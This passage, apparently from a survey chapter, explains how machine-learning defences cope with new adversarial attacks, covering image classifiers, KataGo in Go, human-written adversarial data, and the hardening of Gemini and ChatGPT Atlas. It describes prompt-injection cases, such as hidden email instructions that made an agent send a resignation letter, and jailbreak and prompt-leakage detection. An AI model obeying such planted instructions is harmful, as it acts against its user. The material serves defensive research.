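|---|---|---|---|---|
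| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 4.4% → 18.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 60.9% → 51.5% | 36.0% → 38.3% | 1.8% → 5.1% | 0.4% → 3.1% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 34.3% → 42.4% | 25.7% → 31.8% |

Resistance to warps improved in every row, although neither the training nor the measured expansion functions covered them. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. The gains were also uneven. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network did no better against ℓ2 changes with the extra term (24.4%) than without it (24.9%).

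Combining the term with perceptual training gave a better tradeoff. With the smaller of two LPIPS limits, it raised union accuracy over the four attacks in the earlier CIFAR-10 table from 2.1% to 24.9%, and accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 2.2% to 29.7%. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%, but resistance to ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes fell by about 7 points each. By comparison, "max" training on all four attacks reached 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy.

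### Rejecting doubtful images

All of these methods try to classify every altered image correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead let the network decline to answer. They argue that ordinary adversarial training requires confident answers right up to the edge of the perturbation set, and that a network has no sensible way to extend that confidence beyond it. Low confidence is easier to extend, because being unsure is reasonable almost anywhere far from a real image.

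1. For half of the images in each batch, search within an ℓ∞ limit for the change that makes the network most confident in a wrong class.
2. Replace the label with a blend of the right answer and an even spread over all classes. The right answer gets a share of (1 − size of the change / limit)¹⁰.
3. Train on these images and labels, and on the other half of the batch unaltered.
4. After training, set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean images the network classifies correctly.

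With ten classes, a change one tenth the size of the limit gives the right answer a share of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The right answer's target probability is then 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 41%. At half the limit, the share is about 0.001, and every class has a target probability of almost exactly 10%.

The next table shows error rates, so lower is better. They count wrong answers among the images that the attacker can get past the threshold, so a rejected image does not count as an error. The comparison networks could also reject images.

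| Attack | House numbers: adversarial training | House numbers: confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, used in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, twice as large | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
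| Few pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Repainted border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

In the reported results, this approach transfers best of the three, and it raises accuracy on clean images rather than lowering it. Its clear failure is on larger ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images, where it hardly helped even though the attack is just a stronger version of the one used in training.

These networks are also unusually hard to test. On the house numbers, the best single attack caused 23.6% error, but taking the worst result from 84 attempts on each image raised the error to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, it rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap as a sign that their defence is harder to attack. It could equally mean that the search was still missing attacks, since the training deliberately makes the network's confidence almost flat near the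 limit, which leaves little gradient to follow.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) note in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that strong attacks adapted to each defence have broken most of those proposed, which is a reason for caution about this one. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) suggests a possible weakness in it. The training controls the network's confidence in the true class, but the threshold applies to whichever class scores highest, and the network's confidence in that class may not be low when it misclassifies an image.

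These error rates leave out the harm that rejections cause. If a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, so an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can succeed without causing a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tested a confidence-calibrated network on handwritten digits and found that, for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some change of 0.02 or less, although its limit was 0.4. They propose penalising a defence more for rejecting images with smaller changes. A method they designed for this measure lowered the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% under both familiar and unseen attacks.

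## Adding new attacks in rounds as they are found

The defences described so far all have to be ready before an attack arrives. A developer can also wait until somebody finds a new attack, fine-tune the model on it and release the updated version, much as software companies patch security holes. Each update takes far less computation than training a new model on every known attack at once, and the developer doesn't have to guess what attackers will think of next.

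Patching can fail in two ways. The next attack may work as well as the last one, so the developer never catches up. Fine-tuning on a new attack can also erase protection against older ones, just as fine-tuning against distractors made one language model worse at maths.

### A target that allows time for repairs

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a single fixed model is unlikely to resist every attack that people will invent. They note that in an earlier benchmark with many kinds of image attack, the best defence was only 3.3% accurate under the attack that hurt it most. They would therefore judge a defence partly by how quickly it recovers.

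Their standard, continual adaptive robustness, sets two limits on a model's loss and a grace period. Let K(t) be the attacks that the developer knows about at time t. Let L(t) be the model's average loss when each image meets whichever attack in K(t) does it the most harm. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, state the requirement in a form equivalent to this:

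**L(t) ≤ δᵤ if the developer learned of any attack less than Δt ago, and L(t) ≤ δₖ otherwise**

The limit δₖ, for attacks the developer has had time to deal with, is stricter than δᵤ. Suppose the loss is the error rate, δₖ is 40%, δᵤ is 70% and the grace period Δt is a week. On the day a researcher publishes a new way of warping pictures, the model is allowed to get up to 70% of images wrong. A week later, its error rate has to be back below 40%, counting warps and all the older attacks together, so an update that loses protection against the older attacks doesn't meet the limit.

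The standard has two gaps. An attack that only the attacker knows about isn't in K(t), so the damage it does doesn't count. If a new attack turns up every five days, a one-week grace period never ends and the stricter limit never applies. The position paper also describes a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the developer has to work out a repair from only the altered inputs that attackers send, without knowing the method behind them.

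### Forgetting, and a penalty that reduces it

The 2025 paper tests continual robust training, a direct way to pursue this standard. The developer starts with ordinary adversarial training on known attacks, then briefly fine-tunes the model whenever a new one appears. On CIFAR-10, the attacks arrived in the order ℓ2 changes, warps, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring. The table shows the results when each update used only the newest attack.

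| Latest training | No attack | ℓ2 | Warp | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 changes | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warps | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

After three updates, union accuracy was hardly better than at the start. Protection against warps rose to 54.5% but was almost gone two updates later. ℓ2 protection fell when the network trained on warps and recovered when it trained on ℓ∞ changes, so a network seems to forget more when the new attack is less like the old one. Training against one attack can also make the next one easier. Training on warps cut accuracy under ℓ∞ changes from 28.4% to 6.1% before that attack was introduced.

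To limit the damage, Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs:

**minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ worst loss in C(x) + λ × the maximum over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]**

C(x) contains the versions of image x that the current attack allows, and h gives the network's score for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities. The penalty resembles variation regularisation, but it measures the distance from the original image instead of the distance between two altered ones. It comes from a bound on how differently a network can perform under two attacks:

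**loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M × (V₁ + V₂) + D**

V₁ is the greatest distance that attack 1 can move the outputs for an image, averaged over a sample of images, and V₂ is the same measure for attack 2. M limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. D allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The reasoning is much the same as for variation regularisation, except that neither perturbation set has to contain the other.

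For the usual logarithmic loss, M is √2. If ℓ2 changes move the outputs by 0.5 on average and warps move them by 1.5, the two losses can differ by at most about 2.8, leaving D aside. This limit is loose, since a loss of 2.8 means giving the right answer a probability of only 6%. The bound also limits only the gap between the two losses, so a useless network that gives every image the same scores would have no gap. V₂ is unknown until the second attack arrives, so the developer can only hope that penalising output movement under the first attack will also reduce it under the second.

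On CIFAR-10, that hope was partly justified. A network trained only on ℓ2 changes classified 48.2% of warped images correctly with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The penalty reduced accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. The next table compares union accuracy for different ways of fine-tuning after all four attacks had been introduced.

| Attacks used in each update | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
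|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| One known attack per batch, favouring those that cause most errors | 29.4% | 34.9% |
| The worst known attack for each image | 36.0% | not reported |

The penalty adds 5.48 points in the middle row. Continuing to train on the old attacks adds much more, raising union accuracy by 27 points even without the penalty. Training on the worst known attack for each image, without the penalty, does slightly better still, and the total training time is almost the same, at about 27 hours. The penalised method's last update was faster, taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, and its network already had a union accuracy of 31.3% before the first update, compared with 1.2% without the penalty. Both advantages matter for a standard with a grace period, although the two methods offered similar protection before the later updates.

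Training a new network on all four attacks from the start reached 37.4% in 61 hours. Training from scratch also did better than fine-tuning in rounds on two other image collections. Networks trained with the penalty are still vulnerable to new attacks. Over a list of twelve attacks, the penalty raised the union accuracy of a network trained only on ℓ2 changes from 0.1% to 5.9%.

A developer can also reduce forgetting by keeping some parts of the network separate. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) gives each new attack its own router, a small layer that selects from a shared pool of trainable components. After training on seven attacks in turn, the network classified between 60.7% and 64.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, depending on the attack. The best competing method, which replays stored examples of old attacks, scored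 54.8% to 57.7%. Each figure is for a single attack used in training, so the results show how well the network retains its defenses, not how it would handle an eighth attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The board game Go seems well suited to patching because an attacker can make only legal moves. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In earlier work, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games but loses to amateurs. The opponent lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring when it is about to be captured. A human player could easily save the ring by capturing the group inside it first.

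Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each one. In the first, KataGo's developer had, from December 2022, started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which might not share the weakness.

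The table shows how often the new opponents won. Search is the number of steps the defending program takes to look ahead before each move, and more search makes it stronger. The last column compares the computation used to produce each opponent with that used to produce the defender, including any earlier versions they were built from.

| Defence | Opponent | Opponent's wins | Opponent's computation |
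|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 search | 10% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| More practice positions (May 2024) | Another ring attack | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last opponent in the series | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
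| Nine rounds | Opponent trained separately | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

Every defence lost to a newly trained opponent. The transformer's figure of 467% is less reassuring than it looks, because it mostly reflects the compute used for the original attack, which Tseng and colleagues took as a starting point. Adapting that attack took about 409 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day), fewer than the 563 they used to train the transformer.

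KataGo's patch shows the cycle most clearly. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attack, but it lost to a new ring attack and to a "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then kept it from recovering. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older opponent for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 75% of its games against KataGo.

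In the nine-round experiment, all the earlier games stayed in the training data, and with a little search, each new version of KataGo usually beat every previous opponent. The problem was therefore not forgetting, but failure to learn a rule that also covered the next opponent. The hardened program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

The patches did help at a search of 4,096, where the separately trained opponent won only 4% of games, compared with 81% at 512. The original attack had beaten the undefended program almost every time at 4,096. But the last opponent in the series still won 42% of games at the highest search level, so more search doesn't make the defence safe.

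### When people write the attacks

Patching in rounds has a longer history with text. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, retrained the classifier on the successful messages, and repeated the process. Workers could score up to five points by fooling the classifier, and they averaged 4.56 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

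The researchers then let workers write their messages as replies in a conversation, and the score rose to 2.89. An encouraging "yes" is harmless on its own but not in reply to somebody who asks whether to hurt themselves. Three rounds had made one kind of attack much harder, but they had not prepared the classifier for this one because it had been trained only on single messages.

The classifier continued to perform almost as well on earlier attacks, since each round's training included them. On messages from the first round, its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed offences, fell only from 79.0 to 78.2 between the second update and the third. But on the ordinary Wikipedia comments it was originally trained on, its score fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over the three rounds.

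This process is called *dynamic adversarial data collection* when people write examples against a model that keeps improving. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran it for 20 rounds to see whether continuing for many rounds helps. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly, and collected 550 statements per round in each of three ways. One group of workers wrote statements with no model to fool. A second group earned a bonus for fooling a model that never changed, and a third for fooling a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

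The test consisted of about a thousand new statements that experts wrote about the same passages, without trying to fool any particular model. Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on statements aimed at the updated model gave the best results, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements. The resulting model was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people.

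That model was of the same type as the one the workers had been attacking, so its success might have been specific to that type. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained a different model, ALBERT, on each collection. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary statements, 84.6% with those aimed at the fixed model and 85.8% with those aimed at the updated one. The collections ranked in the same order as before, but the advantage of the last group over ordinary statements shrank to 16% fewer errors.

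These results look much better than those in Go, but the two experiments measure different things. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished defence, while Wallace and colleagues used a fixed set of questions. Workers found the updated model harder to fool as the rounds went on, but they still succeeded in round 20, for example with a statement about how many aunts and uncles the scientist Michael Faraday had. The gain was also narrow, since all three kinds of training left the model about as accurate as before the experiment on two established tests with other passages.

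### Repeated hardening of deployed models

AI companies now run similar rounds on products with millions of users, mainly to defend against prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. An agent asked to summarise an inbox might instead forward private messages to a stranger.

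*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such instructions. The team used automated attacks to find wordings that worked, paired each with a response that carried on with the user's request, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. In the training examples, attackers tried to misuse an email tool but never a calendar tool. The table compares the success of new attacks, found separately for each model, on Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5.

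| Attack method | Email tool, 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

On average, attacks succeeded about 47 percentage points less often. (The paper calls this a 47% reduction, but the relative reduction is slightly more than half.) Some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool. It carried over best against random-looking text, perhaps because such text is easy to recognise anywhere, and almost disappeared against TAP. All three methods had also helped to produce the training data, so the table doesn't show what would happen with an entirely new kind of attack.

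On 1,799 prompts containing older attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though none of the tools involved had appeared in the training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had not also tested it with the adapted attacks.

Unlike the hardened Go program, Gemini 2.5 showed no noticeable loss of general ability. Retraining helped least against TAP with the calendar tool, where a much simpler measure worked better. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend combining several layers of protection.

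OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to invent attacks. Before settling on an attack, this model can try it in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one attack, instructions hidden in an email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. When the model discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and releases the updated version.

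The attacker also found strategies that human testers had missed, and repeated rounds need that kind of variety. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the updates, and it says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, and had built it into the training of its released models. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. OpenAI also observed in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, rather than plain commands to ignore earlier instructions.

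The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the companies' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. He points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. If those attempts were a random sample of what attackers do, the success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but that estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new method.

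### What makes a new round useful

Whether a round of training helps a model handle attacks it hasn't met, or only the one just added, depends largely on how varied the new examples are. Wallace and colleagues compared equal numbers of statements from their three collections. Those aimed at the updated model contained about 25,600 different pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary collection, and were less similar to one another.

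The statements written to fool the updated model also contained fewer shortcuts. A model shown only the statement, without the passage, chose the right answer for 75.4% of ordinary statements but only 69.7% of those aimed at the updated model. The figure was similar for statements aimed at the fixed model, at 69.3%, but those were the most alike of the three collections. Having any model to fool seems to discourage the easiest shortcuts, and having one that keeps changing seems to also encourage writers to try new approaches.

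The Go opponents were less likely to vary because each one in the nine-round series started from the one before. All nine attacked with a ring, changing only its size, its position and the shape of the stones inside. These changes hardly matter to a human player, but KataGo had to learn almost every variation separately. The gift attack came from an opponent that started from a much earlier version, before the original attack had settled on rings. This is only weak evidence that starting afresh produces different attacks, since another opponent with the same starting point went back to building rings.

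More rounds can make up for limited variety, but only if the developer has the resources to run them. In Go, the nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much, so finding the next opponent took far more compute than learning to beat a known one. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and suggest looking for ways to generate them with less compute. Nobody has yet tested this on a large enough scale. For human-written examples, Wallace and colleagues estimate that each statement aimed at an updated model costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a developer who can pay for only a few rounds might do better with ordinary examples.

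An attacker that adapts is essential, but it can get stuck. In rounds five, six and eight of the Go experiment, the new opponent did poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. The ninth opponent beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search, so the earlier opponents had probably failed to find attacks that existed. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could easily have concluded that the defence was working.

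The effort needed to find each new attack is a better, though noisy, sign of progress than the failure of old attacks. Adapting an opponent to beat KataGo's December 2023 version took 1,098 GPU-days. Adapting one to beat a version with five more months of patching took 293. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the first case, not to KataGo becoming easier to beat, but the figures give no evidence that attacks were running out.

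## Testing a defence on kinds of attack it has never seen

A developer who patches a model in rounds learns whether a defence covers the next attack only when that attack arrives. To find out sooner, the developer can leave some attacks out of training and test the defence on them, as stand-ins for attacks nobody has invented yet. The result depends heavily on what the developer leaves out.

### What a random split measures

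The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the examples, train on perhaps 90% and test on the rest. This works well when future inputs will resemble the collected ones. But collections of attacks contain many near-copies, because people and programs write them from templates. Suppose a program produces 1,000 attacks by combining ten sentence frames with 100 harmful requests. After a random split, each frame appears about 90 times in training and ten times in the test. A detector that has memorised the ten frames gets a perfect score, but it might miss every attack that uses a new frame.

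Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured how much this matters for detectors that label a prompt as harmless or as an attempt to hijack a model. Akhi designed a collection of 5,441 synthetic prompts to remove two obvious shortcuts. Malicious and harmless instructions both appear inside and outside a quoted document, and some harmless prompts contain typical attack words such as "ignore".

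The detector scored 100% on a random split, but about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. For a second test, Akhi withheld three kinds of attack from training: disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy dropped to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that calling every prompt an attack would have scored.

The detector still caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on in the second test, so the new documents and wordings used there don't seem to explain the drop. In repeated runs, all the attacks it missed were of the withheld kinds. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions and only 18.2% of the disguised ones, so its overall accuracy depends on how many of each the test contains. There were 300 disguised attacks and 180 split ones, and swapping those numbers would have raised accuracy by about seven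 points.

More data of the familiar kinds didn't help, since training on a quarter of the prompts gave 76.2%. Adding 24 examples of disguised and split attacks raised accuracy on the remaining ones, tested together with the harmless prompts, from 66.7% to 96.5%. The improvement extended to templates that the 24 examples didn't use. However, Akhi also wrote disguised prompts with harmless instructions inside. The detector labelled 92.0% of these correctly before it was trained on the 24 examples, and only 9.3% afterwards. It had learned to label most disguised prompts as attacks, even harmless ones, which would have looked like an improvement on a test made up only of attacks.

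One detector may have been trained on attacks that are new to another. ProtectAI v2, a detector already in public use, scored 93.6% on Akhi's second test without further training, probably because its training data had covered more kinds of attack. But it caught only 36.7% of 60 human-written injections from a different collection.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer can make the check more systematic by leaving out each dataset in turn. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's activations.

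In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests each part with a detector trained on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out a whole dataset each time instead. The table compares the two methods by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

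| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap, from unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 91.2% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.8% | 84.5% | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 99.8% | 82.9% | 16.5 points |

With Llama, a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% of the time in the second. Using some datasets' official test sets made no difference (99.7%), because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

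One reason for the gap is that eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can get the label right just by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two classes.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations into features, each meant to represent a single concept, and measured how far each feature's weight in the detector depended on any one dataset:

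**retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (the feature's weight with that dataset left out ÷ its weight with every dataset included)**

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.9 when the detector is trained without a set of emails, and 0.06 when it is trained without a set of password games. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all the evidence that it signals an attack came from the password games. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. By that standard, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma, though other cut-offs gave shares from 14% to 56%.

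When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers work on new sources also failed to close the gap, and the best gained 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the information that identifies datasets, lost 1.75 points overall, gaining 21.4 on one dataset but losing 34.4 on another. The signs that a prompt is an attack seem to overlap with the signs of its source.

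The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The leave-one-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors (Fomin merged two of the datasets). If their scores are on different scales, pooling lowers the AUC even when each detector ranks its own prompts well. A dataset is also not the same as a kind of attack. Two datasets may contain the same kind, which makes the test too easy, or a dataset may have odd formatting that real attacks lack.

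### A detector that passed

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a far better result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. They left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms.

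The four families produce their queries in different ways. One paraphrases, one uses mathematical optimisation, one trains an agent to attack, and one makes random changes to existing prompts. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, then classifies the shape and strength of the resulting network, so it doesn't depend mainly on the wording of any single query. All four families pursue the same goal through long runs of related queries, so they differ little in what AdvGuard measures. In Akhi's test, by contrast, the withheld attacks differed from the training attacks in exactly the surface features the detector had learned.

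Choosing a feature that all known attacks share is good design, and it may be why AdvGuard succeeded where the others failed. But the leave-one-out test can't show that future attacks will share that feature. The test was also easier than the paper's main experiment, because it used ready-made networks, half of them from attacks. In the main experiment, when attack queries made up a tenth of a mixed stream, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of them, depending on the attack and the harmless traffic, with false alarm rates of up to 3.4%.

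### The family that an average hides

When a test covers more families of attack, an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that examine a language model's internal signals, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. The next table shows the results for one detector, MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts. The bank contained ordinary harmful requests but no examples of the twelve families. The researchers set the detection threshold to give false alarms on about 5% of harmless prompts from real users.

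| Language model | Average detection, twelve families | Detection, worst family | AUC, same family | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.0% | 3.4% | 90.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 74.2% | 0.2% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 60.8% | 10.8% | 92.5% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | 2.6% | 85.0% | 4.2% |

A detector can have an AUC of 91.8% on a family of attacks and still catch almost none of them. For example, a threshold might be set so that only five of 100 harmless prompts exceed it. If every attack in a family scores higher than 92 of those prompts but lower than the other eight, the AUC is 92%, but the detector catches none of the attacks because they all fall just short of the threshold.

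Lowering the threshold would catch them but also cause more false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. With 5% false alarms and 74.2% detection, it flags about 50,000 harmless prompts and 742 attacks, so only about one flag in 68 is correct. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, point out that even modest false alarm rates can make a detector unusable for this reason. They also found that the best detector changed from one test setting to another. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

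A false alarm rate set on one kind of prompt may not hold on another. When MTK's threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on a tidy collection of instructions instead of real conversations, the rate on real users' prompts was 11.6% to 27.2%.

Adjusting a defence to catch the attack family it handles worst can also reduce its detection of other families. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 600 malicious reference prompts from one source with prompts resembling a family that it usually missed. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

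A developer can't rely on a detector's confidence to flag the unfamiliar attacks it misses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) used one collection to set a threshold for each of three released detectors, then kept the thresholds fixed while changing the attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Regardless of that share, the detectors assigned the missed attacks an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless.

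### Close variants of one question

Passing one example from a family is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 136 questions that people find easy and wrote three close variants of each, for example by renaming the people or rearranging a picture. They gave each version to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each.

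| Model | One version, one try | All four versions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some drop is inevitable when all sixteen answers have to be right. Gemini 4 Carbon got a single version right on all four tries 93.8% of the time. If its failures on different versions were unrelated, it would have passed 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the families. It passed 80.5%, so its failures on one version were only weakly related to its failures on the others. A developer who had tested only one version of each question would have learned little about the other three.

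Some of the failures are also systematic. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. No reviewer had noticed anything ambiguous about the variant that most models failed.

Most of these questions are not misleading inputs, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. Kelly and colleagues kept only versions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer failures. They published about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

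### Contests with unseen attacks

Researchers who study fake speech have run tests with unseen attacks for more than a decade. In the ASVspoof contests, teams build detectors that tell genuine recordings from synthetic or converted voices. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the procedure. The organisers release labelled attacks for training and tuning, then unlabelled recordings for the final test, and publish the answers afterwards. (LivDet, a similar series for fingerprint scanners, has included fake fingers made from materials missing from the training data.)

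*t-DCF* (2018) reports that the 2015 test mixed five familiar attacks with five new ones. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports that in the 2019 contest, two standard detectors did much worse on the attacks in the final test than on those used for tuning.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the most demanding contest in the series up to then. The contest used eight attacks for training, eight others for tuning and sixteen more for the final test, with different speakers in each part. The makers of the tuning and final attacks could adjust them against stand-in detectors. Results use the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones.

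| System | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| First baseline | 36.0% |
| Second baseline | 29.1% |
| Best team using only the contest's data | 8.6% |
| Best team also using outside data | 2.6% |

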